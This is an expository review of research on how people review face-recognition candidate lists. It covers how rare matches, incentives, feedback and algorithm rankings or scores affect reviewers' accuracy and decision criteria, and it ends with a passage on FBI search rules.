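Real finds are probably even rarer than the estimate, which comes from a 2007 BBC report, because not every fraud has a mate in the gallery. For example, someone who applies for a first passport in a stolen name produces a non-mated list. Reviewers may not even know when they have made a find, because the case goes to a specialist and they get the satisfaction only if somebody reports back.

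A reviewer who gets worse also gets fewer rewards. Someone who slips from selecting half of the mates to selecting a quarter makes eight finds a year instead of 16. In a month, that means one find or none instead of one or two, a difference too small to tell from luck.

Fraudulent passport applications, at 0.25% of the total, are rarer than tumours in mammograms but far more common than firearms among airline passengers. Boudry and colleagues put tumours at 3% of mammograms and firearms at about ten per million passengers.

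### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Some of the first research on it concerned baggage screening, where Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 and 2007 that people became more cautious about reporting dangerous items when those items were rare. They missed more of the real items and raised fewer false alarms over harmless ones, according to the summary in *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* (Davis, Dray and colleagues, 2021).

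The drop in false alarms suggests that screeners apply a stricter criterion, looking at the knife but deciding that it isn't enough like one. If they had lost the ability to recognise a knife, they would miss more knives but have no reason to raise fewer false alarms. A screener may also give up before reaching the knife, which reduces false alarms too, because fewer harmless objects are examined. On a candidate list, either habit would produce reviewer misses, and giving up early would affect the bottom of the list most.

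The psychologist Goldinger, who ran one of the main experiments on rare mismatches between faces, thinks that people who often find targets miss few of them because each find is satisfying and rewards them for staying vigilant (The State Press, *Study shows security agents cannot match faces to pictures*, 2014). His example is a bartender, who sees many fake identity cards and so should be good at spotting them. If so, the skill doesn't seem to carry over to places where fakes are rare. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) tested people who check identity cards for a living and found them no better at it than anybody else. Davis and colleagues note that these professionals, who included bartenders and security staff, were also prone to the low-prevalence effect.

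### Rare mismatches at an identity check

Most of the research with faces simulates identity checks at a border post or shop counter. A participant sees a face beside an identity card and says whether the face and the card's photo show the same person. Nearly everyone at a real counter presents their own card, so mismatches are the rare event.

According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, participants in Papesh and Goldinger (2014) missed 25% of mismatches when half of the face pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. (Davis and colleagues give slightly lower figures, 20% and 45%.) Participants answered faster on the mismatches they missed than on those they caught, which suggests they looked less carefully.

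Papesh and Goldinger, and later Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018) in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, tried warning people after each wrong answer, telling them to deliberate, and letting them change their minds. People kept missing rare mismatches.

In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell (2010) found that participants detected mismatched faces equally well whether mismatches made up 2% or 50% of the pairs. The result held when participants could sort the faces as cards and look at them as often as they liked, and also when viewing time was short. The researchers concluded that the rarity of impostors at passport control does not impair an officer's ability to detect them.

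Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, dispute that interpretation because of how the 2010 experiments chose their pairs. Each participant judged 50 pairs, and the experiments compared the groups on the last pair, which was always a mismatch. One group had already seen 24 mismatches and the other none. But the two faces in the final pair looked much more alike than those in the earlier mismatches. The first group may have learned from 24 easy examples to expect mismatches to be obvious, and then missed the harder one at the end.

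The objection is fair, but it only explains why people who saw many mismatches might have done badly. It doesn't show that the other group did worse because they saw none. A bigger weakness is that each person in the 2% condition judged only one mismatch. The photographs were also all taken on one day, so true matches looked very similar and any mismatch would have stood out.

Weatherford and colleagues tested these possibilities with their own students. In the first experiment, 91 students judged 140 pairs of same-day photographs, of which 20%, 50% or 80% were mismatches. Rarity moved the criterion towards the more common answer but did not reliably change d′, which measures how well the students told matches from mismatches. Two further experiments used photographs taken further apart in time, with 10%, 50% or 90% mismatches. Rarity again affected the criterion, but students were also worse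 at telling matches from mismatches when mismatches were rare.

### When people don't know what is rare

The second of those experiments also varied feedback. Some students were told after every answer whether they were right, some only when they were wrong, and some never. Students given either kind of feedback made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rare, but rarity had no reliable effect without feedback. Each of the nine conditions had only about nine of the 83 students, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. In the third experiment, the criterion shifted even without feedback, although accuracy again did not reliably change.

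Weatherford and colleagues' explanation is that feedback directs attention to the features that usually lead to the right answer. If nearly all pairs match, feedback keeps confirming that resemblances mattered, and students stop weighing differences. Feedback also shows people how uneven the mix of matches and mismatches is, which they might otherwise not notice.

Davis and colleagues tested the role of knowledge more directly. In their first experiment, 769 people judged 50 pairs each without being told that matches or mismatches might be rare. The low-prevalence effect didn't appear, and the criterion moved towards the rare answer instead of away from it. In the second experiment, 841 people were told at the start whether the pairs would show mostly the same person, mostly different people, or about equal numbers of each. They missed more of the matches when matches were rare.

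*Imposter identification in low prevalence environments* also reports a shift towards the rare answer, with participants more inclined to say that faces did not match when impostors were uncommon. Outside face matching, people sometimes widen a category when examples of it become scarce and nobody corrects their judgements. A participant who sees few mismatches may similarly begin to treat smaller differences as mismatches.

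The two experiments by Davis and colleagues also bear on Goldinger's idea about satisfaction. In both, the rare match or mismatch appeared in only five of 50 pairs. If a shortage of finds were enough to make people careless, both groups should have missed more of them, but only those who knew what to expect did. Expectation therefore seems to matter more than satisfaction, at least in a test that takes under an hour. However, the groups differed because the second experiment recruited people who were fairly good with faces, and years of work without finds could still reduce a reviewer's interest.

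Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, complicate this account. Their 78 participants saw a computer's verdict on each pair of faces, but received no feedback and no warning that mismatches could be rare. Accuracy did not reliably differ between blocks with 50%, 10% and 5% mismatches, yet participants were more inclined to answer "match" in the two blocks where mismatches were rare. Perhaps they learned to expect matches from the computer's verdicts, which were mostly "match" in those blocks. The accuracy result is weak evidence, because the 10% block contained only four mismatches and the 5% block only two.

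| Experiment | Rare pairs | Feedback or warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papesh and Goldinger | Mismatches, 10% | Feedback on errors | Missed about twice as many |
| Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell | Mismatches, 2% | No feedback | No effect |
| Weatherford and colleagues, second experiment | Either kind, 10% | Feedback for some | More errors on rare pairs, but only with feedback |
| Davis and colleagues, first experiment | Either kind, 10% | Neither | Leaned towards the rare answer |
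| Davis and colleagues, second experiment | Either kind, 10% | Warning | Missed more matches when these were rare |
| Kokje and colleagues | Mismatches, 5% or 10% | Neither | Leaned towards "match", no reliable change in accuracy |

Whether participants knew that mismatches were rare explains most of the differences in this table, but one thesis contradicts this explanation. *An analysis of face matching accuracy and related variables* pooled earlier studies and found that the share of mismatches had no significant effect on accuracy. A follow-up experiment found that making people aware of the share reduced the low-prevalence effect. This conflict remains unresolved. The experiments with informed participants are more relevant to a passport office, though, because its reviewers already know that most applicants are honest.

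### Rare matches on a candidate list

A border officer sees mostly matches, so one who leans towards the common answer will say "same person" and let an impostor in. The same tendency causes the opposite error in list review, where most faces are strangers and the reviewer says "no match" even when the person sought is there. If one list in 400 contains that person, and each list has eight faces, only one face in 3,200 is a match.

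White and colleagues expected detection to be worse at work than in their test, based on experiments with rare *mismatches*. Taken literally, those experiments show people becoming too willing to say "same person", which on a list would produce more false selections and fewer misses. Their expectation follows only if people lean towards whichever answer is common, rather than towards "same person" in particular.

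The second experiment by Davis and colleagues supplies much of the missing evidence, because some of its participants knew that matches would be rare.

| Share of pairs that match | Matches recognised | Different people accepted as the same | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 15% | 2.53 |
| 50% | 80% | 14% | 2.21 |
| 10% | 70% | 11% | 2.23 |

When matches fell from half of the pairs to a tenth, participants recognised ten percentage points fewer of them and mistook slightly fewer pairs of different people for matches. They could tell faces apart as well as before (sensitivity stayed the same), but they required more resemblance before calling a pair a match (the criterion rose from 0.14 to 0.35). Making mismatches rare had less effect. Participants caught 85% of mismatches when they made up a tenth of the pairs and 86% when they made up half.

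Davis and colleagues recruited the participants for the 50% condition later, after journal reviewers asked for it, so assignment to the conditions was not random, which weakens the design. However, the groups had similar ages and similar scores on earlier face tests, and the comparison between 10% and 90% matches, which does not include the late recruits, shows the same drop in recognised matches.

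These tests still used pairs of faces, and even in the rarest condition one pair in ten was a match. With a list, reviewers can also miss the mate by stopping before they reach it. They may also select the strongest candidate in a list when they would have rejected the same face on its own. The effect probably runs in the same direction for lists, but its size at one mate in 400 is unknown.

### What feedback teaches when mates are rare

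In Alenezi and Bindemann's experiments, feedback after each answer sometimes kept people from getting worse during a session. Half of the pairs showed different people, so the feedback often corrected both false matches and missed matches. If few lists contained the person being searched for, a reviewer who got feedback on every list would hear "correct" after almost every "no match", and would learn mainly that "no match" is a safe answer.

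Reviewers get worse feedback than that in ordinary work. Weatherford and colleagues observe that someone who wrongly rejects a genuine identity card often finds out, because the holder produces another document, while someone who accepts a fake never sees its owner again. A passport reviewer may hear from a specialist about an honest applicant they selected by mistake, but hardly ever about a fraudster they missed, so nearly every correction encourages them to select fewer people.

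An office could correct the imbalance by planting candidate lists known to contain the person being searched for, which would also make finds more frequent. It would have to tell reviewers when they missed a match on those lists, because praising their overall share of correct answers would only reinforce the belief that "no match" is a safe answer.

### Setting the criterion by its pay-offs

Becoming stricter when mates are rare isn't irrational. If the aim is to be right as often as possible, it's the best thing to do. Signal detection theory, which supplies d′ and c, also gives the criterion that keeps the total cost of errors lowest. If a reviewer treats each list as one decision, about whether its most convincing face is the mate, the best criterion is

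c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln [(non-mated lists ÷ mated lists) × (cost of a false selection ÷ cost of a miss)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rarity pushes the criterion up, and a high cost for misses pulls it down. Suppose that an office reviews 10,000 lists, of which 25 contain a mate, and that its reviewers have a d′ of 2. The table gives the best they can do at different costs.

| How much worse a miss is than a false selection | Best criterion | Mates found, out of 25 | False selections |
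|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 3.0 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 20 times | 1.5 | 8 | 62 |
| 100 times | 0.7 | 16 | 450 |
| 400 times | 0 | 21 | 1,580 |

The reviewers can tell matching faces from non-matching ones equally well in every row. In the first row, they are right on 99.75% of lists but find almost none of the people being searched for. An office that paid a bonus for the percentage of correct answers would be rewarding that result.

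People move their criterion much less than this. With one match in ten and a d′ of 2.2, the formula puts the best criterion 1.0 higher than with equal numbers of matches and mismatches, if both errors are equally bad. Participants in the second experiment by Davis and colleagues moved theirs by 0.21, about a fifth as far. They knew that most pairs were mismatches but not the exact proportion, so they couldn't have calculated the best setting. A reviewer who adjusted fully to the odds would be useless to a passport office, so it helps that people adjust so little.

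People also differ in how readily they adjust their criteria. Layher and Miller (2020) tried to shift people's criteria in tests of memory and visual detection by changing the instructions, the pay-offs and the share of targets. Some people shifted well and others not at all, and they tended to respond the same way when tested again. In face matching, *A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, by Baker, Mondloch and colleagues, reports that someone inclined to answer "same" on one test tends to do so on another (a correlation of 0.59). It also cites evidence that people who are poor at matching faces adopt more extreme criteria when one kind of pair is much more common or one kind of error carries a heavy penalty. A change in pay-offs might therefore have no effect on some reviewers and make the least able ones shift their criteria too far.

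### Does paying for accuracy help people see better?

Moore and Johnston found that people matched strangers' faces more accurately when given incentives (*Motivational Incentives Improve Unfamiliar Face Matching Accuracy*, 2013). So effort affects accuracy to some extent, and people working without incentives may be performing below their best.

An incentive could raise accuracy by a few points entirely through a better-placed criterion, with no gain in sensitivity. Suppose someone accepts 60% of same-person pairs and 10% of different-person pairs. With equal numbers of each, that person is right 75% of the time. If the incentive only makes them less strict, so that they accept 78% and 22%, they are right 78% of the time with the same d′. In a passport office, the same change would more than double the false selections.

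A bonus can help reviewers find more mates without picking more strangers if it makes them look longer and compare more features. If it only makes them accept less resemblance, they will also pick more strangers. There is no evidence yet that an incentive improves reviewers' ability to tell mates from strangers on candidate lists where mates are as rare as they are at work.

The threat of punishment doesn't obviously produce skill either. In *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, Papesh tested more than 800 notaries, who check identity documents before witnessing signatures and can be legally liable for a fraud they miss. Experience did not make them better at matching faces. The study didn't compare notaries with and without liability, so liability may still have made them somewhat more careful.

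### Paying for finds, or for speed

If an office pays a bonus for each fraudster caught and doesn't penalize false selections, the reviewer's best criterion is to accept anyone. When a leading algorithm lists the candidates in rank order, a reviewer could pick the first one every time without looking and collect nearly every bonus. Specialists would then have to clear all 9,975 honest applicants.

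A reviewer who did this would soon be in trouble, but a bonus can have a milder effect without any cheating. If it makes a reviewer act as if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false selection, instead of 20 times, the reviewer finds 16 fraudsters instead of 8 but makes about 450 false selections instead of 62. Whether the scheme is a success depends on how long a specialist takes to clear an applicant and on what happens to the applicant in the meantime, though a manager who counted only fraudsters would call it one.

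Paying for speed has the opposite effect. Suppose a careful review takes 40 seconds and catches 60% of mates, while a quick one takes 10 seconds and catches 30%. An office that pays by the list pays the quick reviewer four times as much per hour. Over 10,000 lists, the careful reviewer misses 10 of the 25 mates and the quick one misses 17 or 18. The extra misses lower the share of correct answers by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the quick reviewer would look much more productive and just as accurate in the usual statistics.

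A speed target also discourages reviewers from using slower methods that might help. Davis and colleagues had some participants rate the similarity of the eyebrows, nose and mouth before answering. In the first experiment, this raised sensitivity, but 50 pairs took about 30 minutes with the ratings and 12 without. In the second, where participants knew which kind of pair was rare, the ratings did not reliably raise sensitivity. An office can reasonably weigh the uncertain benefit against the extra time, but a reviewer with a quota will skip the ratings.

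### Blame and pressure at work

Few offices pay bonuses of this kind, but reviewers still face consequences for errors through managers, colleagues and complaints, even though nobody chose how severe those consequences should be. Baker and Bindemann (2025) argue that face matching is a problem of decision-making as well as perception. At work, reviewers' decisions also take into account what will happen to them.

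In a passport office, the routine incentives all discourage reviewers from selecting a match. A referral takes time to write up, a specialist may send it back, and an honest applicant may complain about the delay. A reviewer who misses a fraudster faces no immediate consequences and probably never will. Blame after a scandal over a missed fraudster could quickly reverse these incentives, and reviewers would start referring far more people. They would catch more fraudsters for a while, without having become any better at telling faces apart.

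A police reviewer may feel the opposite pressure, toward selecting a face. "No match" gives a detective with an unsolved robbery nothing to work with, whereas a selection provides an immediate lead. If the lead is wrong, the harm comes later and falls mostly on the person in the photograph. Robbers may well appear in a custody database more often than fraudsters do in a passport gallery, which would justify a lower criterion than a passport office should use. But the detective wants a name just as much when the robber isn't in the database, and any name the reviewer gives is then wrong.

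## Do reviewers correct the algorithm or follow it?

The software's ranking can also sway a reviewer. It has already put one face at the top of the list, often with a similarity score beside it. Giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves is called *automation bias*. A reviewer can catch the software's mistakes only by judging the faces without relying entirely on the ranking.

Agencies can combine a person and an algorithm in two ways. In *sequence*, the algorithm produces a result and the person checks it, as in candidate list review. In *fusion*, the person and the algorithm judge the same faces separately, and a formula combines their answers, usually by averaging.

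### Averaging independent judgements

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence for fusion. Participants rated 20 pairs of photographs, chosen because people and older algorithms had found them very hard, from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people. Students did the test in one sitting, while everyone else had three months and could use image software.

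Phillips and colleagues scored each participant by *area under the curve*, or AUC. AUC is the chance that the participant rates a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Like d′, AUC doesn't depend on how much similarity someone requires before answering "same".

| Who made the judgements | Number tested | Median AUC |
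|---|---|---|
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Best algorithm (2017) | 1 | 0.96 |
| One facial examiner combined with the best algorithm | 57 | 1.00 |

The researchers combined an examiner's ratings with an algorithm's similarity scores by converting the scores to the same range as the ratings and averaging the two for each pair. If the algorithm gives a badly lit pair −1 and an examiner who notices a matching scar gives it +3, the combined rating is +1.

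One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. Without an algorithm, it took four examiners to reach a median accuracy of 1.00. But averaging an examiner's ratings with those of a 2015 algorithm, which was about as accurate as the students, did not improve accuracy.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared 57 examiner–algorithm teams with 1,596 two-examiner teams, but the latter were all the possible pairings of the same 57 people. Each AUC was also calculated from only 96 comparisons (12 same-person pairs, each compared with 8 different-person pairs), so the algorithm's 0.96 means it put about four of them in the wrong order. A different set of 20 pairs might have given a different winner.

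The explanation for the result is plausible, however. If two judges make different mistakes, averaging cancels some of them. But *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) notes that combining two judges can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, and measures any benefit against the better judge. Averaging a poor reviewer with a nearly perfect algorithm could easily reduce accuracy.

NIST, which ran the study with three universities, acknowledged in 2018 that forensic casework did not combine examiners and algorithms in this way. Candidate list review doesn't either, because the reviewer judges only faces that the algorithm has already selected. If the algorithm gives the mate a low score and leaves it off the list, the reviewer can't give it the +3 that might have offset that score. The reviewer also usually sees the ranking before deciding, and spends seconds on each face, whereas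 the examiners had months for 20 pairs. Lookalikes that the algorithm scores highly often fool the reviewer too.

An office could get closer to fusion by asking reviewers to rate every candidate on an unranked list and having software average the ratings with the similarity scores. That would still not recover a mate left off the list, and none of these studies tried it.

### Labels on pairs of faces

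Most experiments on checking an algorithm's output use pairs of faces, each with a label such as "same" or "different". Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed students 210 pairs, of which only 15 showed different people. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were correct, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved". Each experiment had 30 students.

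In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels. In the second, they told students that most labels were correct but that they should check each pair carefully. In the third, they removed all the wrong labels from the first two blocks of 70 pairs and gave feedback in the first block, so that students would learn to trust the labels. Wrong labels then appeared in the last block.

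| Experiment | Same-person pairs judged correctly, right label → wrong label | Different-person pairs judged correctly, right label → wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 81% → 72% | 69% → 61% |
| Check the labels | 85% → 66% | 70% → 48% |
| Labels reliable at first | 25 points lower | 39 points lower |

Students couldn't fully ignore the labels even when told to. The third experiment most resembles working with a modern algorithm, which is right so often that its users have good reason to trust it. That experiment also produced the largest drops, but the 39-point figure is very imprecise because each student saw only one different-person pair with a wrong label in the last block.

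In the second experiment, the students also disagreed with 15% of the correct labels on same-person pairs and 30% of those on different-person pairs, so they weren't simply copying the labels.

One possible explanation is that labels draw attention away from the faces. If so, labels should make people worse at telling faces apart. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 343 volunteers, who each rated 12 pairs of faces on paper. Some saw no labels, and the others saw labels that supposedly came from a computer or another person. Each pair was labeled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels contained no useful information.

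| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before volunteers called them a match (the criterion), but the study found no evidence that they changed how well volunteers told faces apart (d′). Human and computer labels had almost the same effect, although volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than a computer's.

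It makes sense for reviewers to shift their criterion towards an accurate label, but not towards a random one. For someone with a d′ of 1.39, the best criterion is about −2.1 after a "same" label and +2.1 after a "different" label if the algorithm is right 95% of the time, its errors are unrelated to the person's, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Howard's volunteers moved theirs by about 0.11 in each direction, which was reasonable because they had no information about how accurate the labels were. But someone who moved so little with a very accurate algorithm would be ignoring most of the information in its labels.

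### Does an assisted person do as well as the algorithm?

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) compared people working unaided, people aided by an algorithm, and the algorithm alone. In five online experiments, members of the public judged 84 pairs of faces unaided and then another 84, this time with some of them seeing a simulated algorithm's decision on each pair. The researchers based these decisions on a real algorithm. It had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so they had to add errors, which in most experiments they placed on the pairs closest to its threshold.

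| Algorithm's accuracy alone | What was different | People unaided | People shown its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Decision only | 75% | 83% |
| 97.6% | Decision and similarity score | 76% | 87% |
| 92.9% | People knew its accuracy | 77% | 84% |
| 92.9% | People did not know its accuracy | 74% | 81% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs people find easy | 75% | 83% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs people find hard | 77% | 83% |
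| 54.8% | People knew its accuracy | 74% | 74% |
| 54.8% | People did not know its accuracy | 76% | 75% |

People were more accurate with help from an accurate algorithm, but never as accurate as the algorithm alone. In the first experiment, the algorithm was right on 82 of the 84 pairs, and participants who saw its decisions were right on about 70. On average, they must therefore have overruled at least 12 of its correct decisions.

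People were not good at correcting the algorithm's errors. When it labelled a pair wrongly, they were less accurate than when they judged unaided, by about 5 percentage points for same-person pairs and 15 for different-person pairs. In the last experiment, one version of the algorithm made its errors on pairs that around nine in ten people or more judged correctly by themselves, and seeing the wrong decision still made people less accurate.

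People followed the algorithm too often when it was wrong and not often enough when it was right. They noticed when it was nearly useless, even without being told, since the algorithm with 54.8% accuracy did not reliably harm their performance. Showing a similarity score with the algorithm's decision made no reliable difference.

Not everybody limits the algorithm in this way. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people who trusted automation more benefited more from its help, though the average assisted person still did worse than the algorithm alone. A relatively skilled subgroup did better than the algorithm alone when they had its help. This supports choosing reviewers for their skill with faces, because a person who is worse than the algorithm on nearly every kind of pair can add little.

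An office can't apply these results to candidate lists by telling reviewers to trust the software. In a pair test, the algorithm gives a decision that a person can accept, but a search with no threshold only ranks the candidates, so the reviewer still has to decide whether the top-ranked face is a match.

### People follow more when they are unsure

People seem to rely more on the algorithm when conditions are harder. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found this when masks covered part of the face.

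Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people relied more on an algorithm when they had less time to look. Their 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw the decision of an algorithm that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 65% on the first answer to 79% on the second. Participants changed their answer on 18% of pairs shown for two seconds and 15% of those shown for ten.

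Most of the changes helped, because the algorithm was usually right. When it was wrong, people's accuracy fell after they saw its decision, by 44% of the initial level with a two-second limit and by 31% with a ten-second limit. The difference between these two drops could be due to chance, since the algorithm made only two errors at each time limit.

Participants' confidence in their answers strongly affected how often they switched to the algorithm's. Those who said they were guessing switched on 30% of pairs when the algorithm was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who answered "definitely" switched on about 7% of pairs whether the algorithm was right or wrong. (These percentages include pairs on which the participant's answer already matched the algorithm's.) Confidence is a reasonable guide up to a point, because people were more often wrong when they were unsure, but it did little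 to help them spot the algorithm's errors.

The ranking may therefore influence list reviewers most when they judge blurred photographs or old portraits. Algorithms are also less accurate on these images, so reviewers may be most tempted to rely on the ranking when it is least reliable.

### A fingerprint examiner's candidate list

The closest experiment to reviewing ranked face lists used fingerprints, where software also returns a list of similar candidates. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) describes the study, and *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), a report to the US Department of Justice, gives the details.

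The researchers added 160 fingerprint marks to the normal work of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study. Each mark came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. About half of the lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. Examiners had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match, and made 55,200 comparisons in total.

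Examiners spent longer on the true match when it was first on the list than when it was lower down, but they did not reliably identify it more often.

| Position of the true match | Share that examiners failed to identify |
|---|---|
| Top | 26% |
| Near the top | 28% |
| Near the bottom | 31% |
| Bottom | 26% |

However, when examiners spent little time on the true match, they were more likely to miss it if it was ranked below first place. This difference shrank as they took longer. The study can't show that haste caused the misses, because examiners may have quickly dismissed prints that looked unlike the mark. Still, if the same thing happens with faces, position would affect reviewers who spend two seconds on each candidate more than it affects examiners making slow comparisons.

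Examiners also spent less time on the true match when the list had 20 candidates than when it had 10. This is direct evidence that experts who believe they are doing real work spend less time on each item when the list is longer. However, these examiners didn't make reliably more errors on the longer list.

False matches were concentrated in the first two places on the list. There were only 49, of which Dror and Wertheim thought 37 might be clerical errors. They argue that position must have influenced examiners who chose a wrong print near the top of a list when the true match was lower down. But if the wrong prints stayed in the order the software gave them, those near the top were also the most similar to the mark, and examiners could have chosen them for that reason alone.

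In a separate experiment, the researchers left the order alone and changed the similarity scores. This had no detectable effect on the examiners' errors.

### Scores beside faces

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested for automation bias on lists of faces. The researchers showed 149 members of the public a security camera image of a robber and three candidates, none of whom was the robber. They randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

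Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the robber. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average similarity rating was 4.2 for whoever had the score of 98, 3.6 for whoever had 90 and 3.2 for whoever had 84. But the scores did not affect whom they picked. Of the 110 people who chose somebody, 35% chose the candidate with 98, 32% the one with 90 and 34% the one with 84.

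The candidate with the highest score was always listed first, so the higher ratings could have come from the position, the score or both. Neither had a clear effect on the final choice, but with 110 choices, the study could have missed a difference of several percentage points. Participants may also have paid little attention to the information, as only 14% passed a check on what they remembered of it. A score of 84 still sounds high, so a list with scores of 98, 60 and 40 might have produced a larger effect.

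Information about a candidate's past influenced choices more than scores did. On a second list, Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned descriptions to three men: one had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the military. Among people who picked somebody, 51% picked the man said to have committed similar crimes, compared with 26% and 23% for the others. The two lists used different faces, so the effects of scores and biographies can't be compared exactly. But hiding a candidate's criminal record looks like a clearer improvement than hiding the score, and it doesn't make the faces harder to compare.

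Stewart and Kukucka cite the fingerprint study as evidence that examiners more often matched whichever print appeared first. The detailed results support this for false matches, subject to the doubt about similarity, but not for true matches overall.

### Do tired reviewers rely more on rank?

None of these studies tests whether tired reviewers rely more on rank. Fysh and Bindemann had students judge 210 pairs without a break, but in the first two experiments they combined the results from the whole session. In the third, they changed the labels between blocks, so the effect of time can't be separated from the effect of growing trust.

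Carragher and Hancock's experiments lasted about 18 minutes. In the second half, participants became more inclined to answer "same", much as people do in longer sessions. The shift was similar whether or not they saw the algorithm's decisions, so it doesn't suggest that fatigue made them rely on the algorithm.

Reviewers might rely more on the algorithm's ranking in longer sessions, because people speed up as a session goes on. Hua and colleagues' participants followed the algorithm more when they had less time to look, and position in the list affected the fingerprint examiners more when they made quick comparisons. A tired reviewer who hurries might compare the first face properly and only glance at the rest. But time pressure differs from fatigue, and a tired reviewer might just as easily answer "no match" without looking carefully at even the first face.

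### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

Stewart and Kukucka suggest that agencies hide the scores and shuffle the candidates, though they did not test either measure. Some fingerprint examiners have also proposed this. Both measures would make the reviewer's judgement more independent of the algorithm, but would also withhold information that is usually correct.

Shuffling is risky if reviewers don't check the whole list with equal care. Suppose a reviewer looks properly at only the first 10 faces on a list of 50. In NIST's 2010 trial, the best algorithm put the mate in the top 10 in 95% of mated searches. After shuffling, the mate would be among the first 10 faces in only about 19% of them. With the leading algorithms of 2018, the figure would fall from over 99% to about 20%. On a shuffled list of eight, a reviewer who looked properly at only the first four faces would miss half of the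 mates on the list, even if they judged those four faces correctly.

The possible benefit of shuffling is harder to estimate. If being first on the list affected reviewers as much as the label "same person" affected Howard's volunteers, they would accept 24% of close lookalikes instead of 21%, and 71% of mates instead of 67%. Across 10,000 lists containing 25 mates in total, they would find one more mate and send about 330 more honest applicants to a specialist. That is a bad trade for a passport office, so removing the bias would be worthwhile if nothing else changed. But if shuffling also meant that reviewers looked properly at only half of the faces, they would find about 8 of the 25 mates instead of 17.

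Hiding the scores while keeping the order avoids this problem. It may not achieve much, because the evidence that scores change people's choices is weak, and it can remove information that the order doesn't provide. Every list has a top-ranked face, but very high scores are much rarer on non-mated lists. At the strict threshold in NIST's 2018 trial, the best algorithm would flag about 23 of the 25 mated lists and only about 10 of the 9,975 others. A flagged list would have roughly a 70% chance of containing the mate, compared with 0.25% for an average list. This calculation uses results from mugshots, and the algorithm would do less well on passport photographs taken ten years apart.

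An office can use that information without showing the reviewer the score. Software could send any list with a very high score to a specialist, whatever the first reviewer decides, so a high-scoring mate that the reviewer missed would still get a second look.

Stewart and Kukucka also suggest showing candidates one at a time, as police do in some eyewitness lineups, to stop people from simply choosing the best match in the group. The Italian experiment with lists of 50 gives a reason to doubt that this would help, because people made fewer false selections when they saw all the faces in a grid.

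They also propose revealing the computer's information only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. The reviewer can then change the decision, but the first answer stays on record. Hua and colleagues used this sequence with pairs, and people still gained from the algorithm's help but also still adopted some of its errors. Recording an answer first therefore does not prevent automation bias, but it lets an office see how often reviewers change their minds and in which direction.

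A reviewer could go through a candidate list in shuffled order, record an answer, and then look again at the face the algorithm ranked first. With a good algorithm, that second look would recover many of the mates that reviewers miss by stopping early, and it would add only one comparison per list. But it would also give reviewers a second chance to pick the closest lookalike on every non-mated list, and nobody has yet measured which effect would be larger.

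## What do agencies and laws require of reviewers?

Agencies' published rules mostly concern what happens after a reviewer picks somebody, such as who must confirm the choice and whether police can make an arrest. They give much less guidance on the review itself, including how many faces a reviewer should look at and for how long.

### The FBI's searches

Police forces across the United States can search the FBI's Interstate Photo System, a national database of photographs taken at arrests. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) reports that it has over 38 million searchable photographs. A force can ask for 2 to 50 candidates and gets 20 by default. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), by the US homeland security and justice departments and the White House science office, explains that the system always returns candidates.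 It therefore works like the zero-threshold searches that NIST calls investigation.

An officer from the force that requested the search reviews the list of candidates. The FBI requires that officer to have taken a face recognition course from the FBI or a vendor. If the officer finds a likely match, that match is only an investigative lead, and police may not arrest anyone based on it alone.

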